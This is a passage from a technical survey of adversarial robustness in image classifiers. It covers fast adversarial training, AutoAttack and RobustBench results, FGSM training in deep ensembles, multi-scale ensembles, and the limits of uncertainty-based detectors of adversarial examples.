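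Researchers have since proposed many other fixes. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network and no extra data, and tested them with the strong attack suite described below. Accuracy under these attacks was 37.3% for plain FGSM training and 43.1% for the random start, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5%, and the best one-step methods came within half a point of that score in less than half the time. These scores make the unstable methods look better than they are, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under PGD during training, which could come from before a collapse.

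Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that robustness can collapse in as few as 75 batches. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three-quarters. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to undo the damage. Resetting the weights to the running average whenever robustness dropped worked in every run of a more elaborate one-step method, but it failed for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts as well.

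A few extra steps may not expose the problem. After the collapse, Pan's network scored 86% under three-step PGD, while ten-step PGD broke it.

### AutoAttack and the best current results

Even 50 steps of PGD can overstate a network's robustness. Pan and Yao tested several methods, including ELLE, which trains networks to have a nearly linear loss around each image. Over three runs, ELLE's average accuracy was 47.2% under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. At least one run evidently produced a network that resisted PGD without being robust.

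AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by 100. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient. The evaluator has no settings to tune, so can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report that, for almost every defence in a large study, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publication had.

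Their public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results in July 2026. The table gives the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets measured in the max norm.

| Dataset and budget | Models listed | Best accuracy under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
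|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network still fails on a quarter of the test images, and the ImageNet result allows perturbations only half as large. Progress on the leaderboard has also stalled, since its newest model dates from 2024. Pan and Yao add that the leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. They warn that this could weaken the separation between training and test images and inflate the results.

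Sources disagree about which models rank first. Both of Bunzel's top entries come from Amini and colleagues, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson first on CIFAR-10 and one by Xu first on ImageNet. The difference may arise because RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, to find the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. The scores in the table are upper limits that a better attack could lower.

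### Adapting the attack to the defence

A standard suite of attacks works best on standard networks, because some other defences can stop the attacks without being robust. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers whose input gradients are zero, that make random choices when they classify an image, or that run their own optimization for each input.

Some defences need to be tested with an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. If a network's logits have been multiplied by 100, the evaluator only has to divide them by 100 before computing the gradient. If the weights are random, the attack should target the average prediction, as Feng and colleagues recommend. RobustBench acknowledges that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardized, so whether an attack fails also depends on the evaluator's effort and skill.

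Some false claims of robustness are easy to catch from the reported numbers. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. With a budget of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. The attack must therefore have failed to find perturbations that existed.

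If a model's uncertainty estimates hold up under FGSM and nobody has tried a stronger attack, that is only weak evidence that they are robust. FGSM increases the loss on the correct class, but it is not designed to keep predictive entropy below a threshold or make the members of an ensemble agree, which is what an attacker would try to do against a system that abstains when unsure. Failure under FGSM does show that the estimates are not robust, because a stronger attacker can do at least as much harm.

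## What do gradient-sign examples do for deep ensembles?

In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested training each network in a deep ensemble partly on FGSM examples. They mainly wanted the networks to give better probabilities on ordinary inputs and be less certain about unfamiliar ones, rather than to resist attackers. Deep ensembles became standard practice, but many later users left out the FGSM step.

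### The recipe

The method combines a loss that is a proper scoring rule, optional adversarial training and an average over networks. Classifiers trained on the cross-entropy already meet the first condition. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole dataset in its own random order. For each training example x with label y, the method makes an FGSM example x' against the network's current weights θ. It then adjusts θ to lower the sum of the losses ℓ on the two inputs:

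ℓ(θ, x, y) + ℓ(θ, x', y).

This is twice the adversarial training loss of Goodfellow and colleagues with α = 0.5, so the same weights minimize both. The recommended defaults are five networks and an ε of 1% of each input's range, or 2.55 for pixels between 0 and 255. Setting ε separately for each input matters for tabular data, where one column may run from 0 to 1 and another into the thousands.

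Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Bagging made the results worse, and different random initial weights and orderings of the training data gave the networks enough variety without it.

For regression, where the target y is a number, each of the M networks outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a normal distribution:

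½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant.

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but raises the first term, so a network does best by predicting the size of its own errors. The ensemble's mean and variance are

μ* = (1/M) Σ μ_m,

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ*².

Suppose two networks predict 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The combined mean is 3 and the combined variance is 2. Half of that variance comes from the noise that both networks predict, and half from the difference between their predictions. A common shortcut was to train networks on squared error alone and use only the spread of their predictions as the variance. On one large dataset, the 80% intervals from five such networks contained just 20% of the test values.

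### Why use the gradient sign?

A scoring rule rewards good probabilities at the training inputs, but not at the inputs between them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted the predicted distribution to change smoothly around each training example. Ideally, they would train on every corner of the small box around it, but an input with D values has 2^D corners, about 10^236 for an MNIST digit. So they used only the corner given by FGSM, where the loss should be highest.

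FGSM treats the loss as approximately linear near x. Under this approximation, the loss at x' exceeds the loss at x by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so training on x' penalizes steep changes in the loss. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, the gradient terms cancel on average and leave almost no penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that noise often leaves the loss unchanged or even lowers it. A maxout network they trained with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 on each pixel still got 90.4% of FGSM examples wrong, with an average confidence of 97.8%.

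Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already proposed a way to smooth predictions without labels. They measure the change in a prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities p and q is Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k) and is zero when the two are identical. Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation r, with a Euclidean norm of at most ε, that maximizes

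KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r)),

and adds a multiple of that maximum to the training loss.

The divergence is at its minimum when r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient step from x can't find this perturbation. Miyato and colleagues instead take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient there and use its direction for the next step. Repeating this leads towards the direction in which the divergence curves most sharply, and one round was enough in their experiments. Computing the whole penalty takes at most three forward and backward passes.

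They compared virtual adversarial training with other techniques on two artificial problems, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Both virtual and ordinary adversarial training gave much lower test errors than weight decay, dropout or random perturbations of a fixed size. This supports the argument about random directions, although a problem with so few points in so many dimensions is unusually easy to overfit. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and set records at the time for learning from sets of photographs that were only partly labelled.

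The two kinds of training can treat an ambiguous input differently. If a network considers a smudged digit equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the FGSM term raises the probability of the recorded label, even at x', while the virtual term only trains the network to keep the same fifty-fifty prediction nearby. Smoothing with FGSM can therefore make a network more confident where it should be unsure. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested the virtual version as an alternative for data with few labels, but did not test it.

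### What the tests found

On MNIST, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles of different sizes, using networks with three hidden layers of 200 units. To test whether the direction of the perturbation mattered, they also trained networks on inputs shifted by random signs. FGSM training improved accuracy, NLL and the Brier score at every ensemble size, and did better than training with random signs. FGSM training and ensembling also helped with a two-layer network and a convolutional one.

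The result was weaker on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. FGSM training helped slightly with one network, and less as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested that small perturbations may hardly move the decision boundary if the classes are already well separated, but they did not settle the question. Another possibility is that averaging several networks already smooths the prediction, so FGSM training would add less.

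They then tested the MNIST networks on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters in the same format. No digit is correct for a letter, so a good network should spread its probability widely. As the ensemble grew, its predictive entropy on letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave nearly certain predictions for some letters. FGSM training made the entropy rise slightly faster still. The networks in the ensembles agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. On a mixture of digits and letters, Monte Carlo dropout made many high-confidence errors, and deep ensembles made far fewer.

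On ImageNet, they tested only ensembling because computing power was limited. A single network had an error of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. Five networks lowered these to 19.1% and 0.809, and ten lowered them to 18.7% and 0.789, so the first five gave nearly 90% of the improvement in NLL.

FGSM training did not significantly help on ten regression datasets. Adding it to deep ensembles made almost no difference, so the regression results that the paper reports for them come from five networks trained without it. It clearly harmed a single network on one dataset, about naval propulsion plants, where the NLL rose from −5.65 to −4.08. (An NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.) This means the typical density that the network gave to the true value fell by a factor of nearly five. A likely reason is that the method keeps the target y fixed when it moves the input. This is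 harmless for a digit, which stays the same digit, but wrong for a quantity that varies smoothly with the input, and the error matters most where the network could otherwise predict very precisely.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that adversarial training helps on some datasets by some measures but is "not strictly necessary in all cases". They found that ensembling significantly improved uncertainty estimates in every case, even with only five networks.

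### Did later users keep it?

The best-known follow-up, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a comparison that Lakshminarayanan co-wrote, dropped the gradient-sign examples. It describes ensembles simply as networks trained independently on the full dataset from random starts. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested ten-network ensembles on photographs with 80 kinds and degrees of distortion, such as blur. The ensembles were the most accurate method, and the best calibrated when the distortion was severe. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them, so the gain did not come only from having more weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, attributed the method's success to random starts. Gillis and Trappenberg note diminishing returns beyond five networks.

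The FGSM step stayed in use longer in work on regression. *Data-SUITE* (2022) uses five networks with FGSM training as a baseline. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) and *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) include the FGSM loss in their descriptions of deep ensembles and note that another attack could replace FGSM.

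Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four networks with and without the step. Their unfamiliar test data had target values above those in training, such as the ages of the oldest people in a collection of photographs. The table gives the NLL (lower is better) for some of their tasks.

| Task | Ordinary data, without FGSM | Ordinary data, with FGSM | Unfamiliar data, without FGSM | Unfamiliar data, with FGSM |
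|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein–DNA binding | −0.427 | −0.431 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Age from photographs | −0.219 | −0.242 | 1.310 | 1.235 |
| Concrete | −1.075 | −1.129 | −0.831 | −0.915 |
| Naval propulsion | −2.735 | −1.513 | −2.580 | −1.380 |

FGSM training improved the average NLL on ordinary data for seven of nine tabular datasets and on unfamiliar data for five. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The large drop in performance on naval propulsion matches the earlier result, even though Jain and colleagues chose ε by its performance on held-out data, which should have limited the damage.

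### Twelve networks fooled together

None of this shows that a deep ensemble resists attack. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, not adversarial ones. Their default ε of 0.01 is also small compared with the 8/255 (about 0.03) usual for attacks on CIFAR-10 and the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. Even with a larger ε, training on single-step examples often fails to protect a model against attacks with many steps.

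Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested whether averaging alone protects against adversarial examples. If each network had different weaknesses, an image that exploited one network's weaknesses should not fool the others, and the average would be correct. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random initial weights, dropout patterns and data orderings, but without adversarial training. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples aimed at the whole ensemble with ε = 0.25, about the same as the 89.4% they had reported for a single maxout network.

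The ensemble of twelve networks still had an error of 87.9% on examples aimed at only one of them. If the ensemble averaged probabilities, one network could shift each average by at most a twelfth, so many of the other eleven must have been fooled as well. An attacker would hardly need to know that the ensemble existed. Networks trained from different random starts differ on unfamiliar letters, where the training data doesn't determine the answer, but they share many of the directions in which a small change to the input causes errors.

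Philippon and Gagné (2023) likewise report, in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed for them. An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate itself. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that made selective prediction with ImageNet ensembles about eight times worse, though larger ensembles were more resistant.

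### The multi-scale ensemble of 2024

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to build an ensemble that resists attack. They first tested ten ordinary networks combined by averaging their logits. This ensemble was somewhat harder to fool than a single network, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to about zero at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Their alternative gives a network four versions of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It also draws predictions from intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final output leaves most earlier layers undisturbed. When the output changes from "dog" to "car", a simple classifier on a middle layer still labels the image "dog". The layers can therefore act as an ensemble within one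 network.

They combined the predictions with a procedure called CrossMax instead of averaging them. CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits, then subtracts from each class's values the highest value any predictor now gives that class. The class's score is the median of the resulting values across predictors, or the third-highest value when the predictors are layers. Suppose the first of two classes is correct, and three predictors give the classes logits of (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 20) because an attacker has fooled only the third. Averaging the logits gives 1.3 and 6.7, which favors the wrong class, while CrossMax gives 0 and −2. Averaging probabilities, as deep ensembles do, would also give the right answer here, because no predictor can contribute a probability above 1.

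The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack meant for models that use randomness. None of the models in the table had adversarial training.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Four resolutions and intermediate layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

The result in the last row would have placed third on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and first for CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-10 figure was measured on 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points, and AutoAttack is a standard suite that nobody had adapted to this defence.

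Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, adapted the attack and traced much of the apparent robustness to masked gradients. Random noise makes each gradient unreliable. CrossMax adds to the problem because a median depends on only one or two predictors at a time, so its gradient carries little information about how to fool the rest. Their first version reported accuracy close to zero, but a bug in their code let perturbations exceed the 8/255 limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that perturbations could therefore reach 160/255.

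Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake. With the proper limit, their attack lowered accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort objected that they had attacked a weaker demonstration model, and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model under a properly limited attack. Both CIFAR-100 results are well above zero, but less than half the accuracy estimated with AutoAttack.

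Fort also argued that some of the remaining failures shouldn't count as errors. At a lecture, an audience saw an attacked image of a house, which the model classified as a road, and one of a sea, which it classified as a mountain. Most people, choosing from a short list of labels, agreed with the model. If a perturbation changes what people see, the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and counting it as an error understates the model's robustness. The test used only two images and a restricted choice of answers, so it can't show how often that happens.

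## Can a model's uncertainty reveal an adversarial input?

A deep ensemble trained on digits gives less certain predictions for letters. If it were also less certain about adversarial images, a system could reject them without classifying them correctly. This idea, like Tanay and Griffin's account, treats natural images as a thin sheet in the space of all images. An attack may push an image off the sheet into a region where the training data hardly constrain the model. Several models that fit the data equally well should then disagree about the image. Smith and Gal (2018) present this as a hypothesis in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*.

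Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that images designed to fool a single network usually fooled an ensemble of twelve as well, which is evidence against using disagreement between networks to detect adversarial inputs. But networks that are all wrong can still disagree about the answer or its probability, and that disagreement is enough for detection.

### How a detector works

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a detector based on Monte Carlo dropout:

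1. Run the input through the network L times (they used 30) with dropout switched on.
2. Measure how much the resulting probabilities vary. If p_l is the vector of class probabilities from pass l, the score is U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖p_l‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ p_l‖². This is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes.
3. Reject the input if U(x) is above a threshold τ, and otherwise return the usual prediction.

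Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 in half the passes and 0.7 in the other half. Each class's probability has a variance of 0.01, so U is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as their threshold on MNIST. The detector caught 96% of the adversarial examples made by FGSM and another simple attack, and rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary digits.

The first figure is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. Lowering τ raises both. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, about 91% of this detector's alarms would be false.

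Many studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Carlini and Wagner recommend also reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a detector with a high AUC can still be useless at thresholds that keep false alarms acceptably low.

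### The early evidence

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined dropout variance with a density score. The density score compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer, φ(x), with those of the training images x_i in the predicted class:

density = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image falls with distance. A low density means that the image doesn't resemble the class the network assigned it to. Feinman and colleagues fed both scores into a logistic regression, which they trained on adversarial examples from the same attacks they tested. The harmless images included some with random noise of about the same size as the attack, so the detector could not succeed just by noticing that an image had changed.

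| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | AUC of both scores, MNIST | AUC of both scores, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Basic iterative method, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Basic iterative method, continued well beyond it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels a lot | 98.7% | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
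| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98.5% | 92.9% | 0.98 | 0.92 |

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Even so, one of them defeated the uncertainty score on CIFAR-10 by continuing to perturb the images past the decision boundary. The dropout passes converged on the wrong class, and uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of the images. The combined detector still did well against this attack because the density fell for 98.8% of the images.

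Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four kinds of approximate Bayesian neural network on MNIST, including Monte Carlo dropout. They adapted FGSM to attack the average prediction of 100 sampled networks. The gradient for this attack is a weighted average of the networks' gradients, with more weight on networks that give the correct class a higher probability. As the perturbation budget grew, accuracy fell, while predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of networks whose prediction differed from the majority's rose. Adversarial examples made for a separate, ordinary network had the same effect.

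Rawat and colleagues concluded that such networks could help detect adversarial examples, but they gave no detection or false-alarm rates. Uncertainty rose in much the same way under random noise, which they took as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as far from the data. But some of their comparisons used a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any digit uniformly grey, and the attack did not take uncertainty into account. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, were similarly hopeful about Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian model. They reported that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many cases.

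### Mutual information or predictive entropy?

Smith and Gal argued that a detector should use mutual information, the part of predictive entropy that comes from disagreement among models. Predictive entropy is also high for an ordinary digit that could be a 1 or a 7, so a detector based on it would raise false alarms.

One test used images halfway between two digits of different classes, made in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes the digits and produces an image unlike any digit a person would write. The second method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. Averaging two codes and decoding the result gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of image, whereas mutual information was high mainly for the superimposed ones.

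The argument also explains why dropout variance had worked. Replacing log p with p − 1, its linear approximation near p = 1, turns the formula for mutual information into the score U. When one model gives a class a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.30, U is 0.080 and the mutual information is 0.082 nats. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.480 and the mutual information is 0.637 nats.

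Smith and Gal themselves pointed out a weakness of mutual information. It can never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction confident also forces mutual information down, even if the attacker doesn't know it is being measured. With two classes, an average probability of 0.99 on the wrong one limits mutual information to 0.056 nats.

Smith and Gal also found gaps in the uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout, where the classifier was very confident about nonsense images. They found them with an autoencoder that encoded each image as two numbers, which let them map the images it could produce and the classifier's uncertainty about each. In one gap, the classifier labelled a shapeless blot a 2. They suggest that the gaps occur because dropout explores variations on a single solution and misses other solutions that fit the data. Pooling the predictions of several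 dropout networks with different random initial weights closed some of the gaps.

Their most realistic test used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, retrained its final part with dropout, and ran each image through it 20 times. The table gives results for a max-norm limit of 5 on the perturbation, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack on the dropout network | Success rate | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
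|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.3% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 90.0% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 91.7% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Mutual information had an AUC of 0.73 against the iterated attacks, which is better than guessing but far too low for a usable detector. Against FGSM examples that did change the label, its AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. More surprisingly, entropy had an AUC of 0.05, meaning that the attacked image had lower entropy than the harmless one in 95% of pairs. A detector that flagged unusually *low* entropy would therefore have scored 0.95, but an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack sooner.

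The attacks targeted the dropout network's predictions and were not designed to lower its mutual information. Smith and Gal expected better approximations to the Bayesian average to make networks harder to fool, but they did not consider dropout alone a convincing defence. Feng and colleagues later studied how well Bayesian neural networks withstand attacks.

### Attacks that include the detector

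Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' scores. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained parameters. Their basic attack looks for a nearby image x' that the network assigns to a target class t:

minimize ‖x' − x‖² + c · max(max{Z_i : i ≠ t} − Z_t, −κ),

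where Z_i is the logit of class i, c balances the two terms and κ sets how far the target class should lead. This attack ignores the detector. The dropout detector caught 75% of its examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

To attack the detector as well, Carlini and Wagner first treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class whose logit exceeds all the others whenever U is above τ, and ran the same attack on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, but this did not show that it withstands most informed attacks. They found that no single value of c worked, because U depends on probabilities, which vary by orders of magnitude.

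In their second attempt, they drew several fixed dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and added up the networks' attack losses, without using U. Once every network gives the target class the highest score, the passes agree and U is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Evading detection by dropout uncertainty took larger changes to the image than fooling the network alone. On MNIST, the average Euclidean norm of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see it. An attacker without the network's weights could train a substitute on other data, and 90% of the MNIST examples made for the substitute also worked on the real system. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the most effective of the ten defences and the only one they had not completely broken. Fooling every dropout pattern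 is about as hard as making an example that transfers to another network, which is harder than fooling one network but clearly possible.

The density score failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker unaware of it, since 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Another detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST, whose border pixels are almost always black. Attacks tend to brighten these pixels slightly, so statistics sensitive to the border reveal the attack. On CIFAR-10 the same statistics did not differ between original and adversarial images. A third detector caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks such as FGSM, but only 81% of those from Carlini and Wagner's basic attack, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

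Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, aimed directly at the uncertainty. They looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes a classifier f wrong while satisfying two conditions:

confidence of f(x + δ) > 0.95, and uncertainty of f(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty of f(x).

The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too erratically with the input for this search to work well. The attack therefore targeted a Gaussian process classifier, which has a probability distribution over functions instead of weights and whose uncertainty varies more smoothly. On two-class problems with spam, digits and clothing, the attack always succeeded, although the confidence was often just below the target, at about 0.948. Keeping the uncertainty low barely affected the size of the perturbation, which for 1s and 9s averaged 0.053 with or without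 this condition.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the same examples to a Bayesian neural network, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. When it misclassified examples made for an ordinary network, its uncertainty was high. The two Bayesian models evidently shared some weaknesses in their uncertainty as well as in their predictions. The test problems were small, and the paper showed the transfer in histograms without measuring a detector's error rates. However, the result on the Gaussian process does not depend on a crude approximation like dropout.

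### Is detection easier than classification?

Rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Call a detector robust on an image x with budget ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x with budget ε/2. Given an altered image x̂, the classifier does the following:

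1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, give that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and give that image's label.

The search always finds an accepted image, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector either rejects images in that range or labels them correctly, so an accepted image must have the correct label. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The option to reject therefore lets a defense tolerate perturbations about twice as large.

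The search in the second step is infeasible for a real network, so the classifier that the proof constructs is too slow to use. Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data and researchers know of no way to use unlimited computation at prediction time to get more robustness from the same data. A very strong detection result should then be as surprising as the classification result it implies.

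Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. One 2019 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. For Feinman and colleagues' detector, the implied accuracy was 43%, compared with 36% for the best classifier. These figures depend on the assumption that each paper tried the strongest possible attacks, but most of the papers had not tried an attack adapted to the detector. It is more likely that the papers missed stronger attacks than that 12 of them had made breakthroughs nobody noticed.

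The check is still useful. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Bunzel listed in July 2026 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. A claim that a detector exceeds this accuracy at 16/255 would imply a new record.

### Testing batches and adding noise

Tramèr's proof concerns decisions about single images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by testing a batch of recent inputs against a reference set of clean images. The paper uses "uncertainty" more broadly than disagreement among models. One statistic compares how widely the network's internal features are spread in the two sets. For the other, the method adds slight random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares the results between the sets. To set the threshold, the method repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recalculates the statistics. This limits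 false alarms to 5% of clean batches, provided the reference set is representative.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who know the detector and try to raise the classification loss while keeping the statistic low. The table shows the share of fully adversarial batches detected on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255.

| Statistic | 10 images, unaware attacker | 10 images, informed attacker | 20 images, informed attacker | 50 images, informed attacker |
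|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| Response to noise | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| Both (USAD) | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The informed attack made the better of the two statistics nearly useless, but the combination still worked well. This is stronger evidence than most detectors have, though the attack was not especially strong. The iterated attacks took only five steps, and the informed attacker's objective had no adjustable weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt shows how much the form of such an objective can matter.

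An attacker is also harder to detect when more of the images come from ordinary users. In batches of 50, USAD detected an attacker unaware of the detector 90.0% of the time when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35.0% of the time when 20% were. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that alerts an operator to look more closely, since an alarm doesn't identify the adversarial images. A harmless change in the incoming data can also trigger an alarm.

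In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured sensitivity to small changes one image at a time. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a slight rotation, blur and noise. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of changes that leave the label the same, and one minus the average shift in confidence. The score was worse than softmax confidence at finding ordinary mistakes in every family of models. Among convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

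They explain this with an inequality. A change can flip the label only if the top logit's lead over the runner-up is at most √2 times the Euclidean norm of the change in the logits. This lead is already visible in the original output. On clean images, how far the logits moved added almost no information beyond the lead about whether the prediction was right.

An attack corrupts the lead itself, and in this case consistency did better than softmax confidence, reversing the earlier result. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 2/255, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. The attacked images tended to look more certain than the clean ones, as in the test with cats and dogs. That attack was not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who also penalized instability could evade it, but then changed the label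 much less often. The lower success rate could mean that stable errors are hard to find within so small a budget, or that a better objective would find them.

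## Are Bayesian neural networks harder to fool?

Monte Carlo dropout only roughly approximates a Bayesian neural network, so a better approximation might resist attack even though dropout detectors are weak. A Bayesian network averages its predictions over the posterior, the distribution over weights that training produces from the prior. If an adversarial perturbation exploits quirks of one set of weights, averaging over many sets might cancel them out. Several papers between 2018 and 2022 argued that Bayesian networks are robust for this reason. Feng and colleagues then found errors in the experiments, and their corrected attacks fooled Bayesian networks about as easily as ordinary ones.

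### Gradients that cancel

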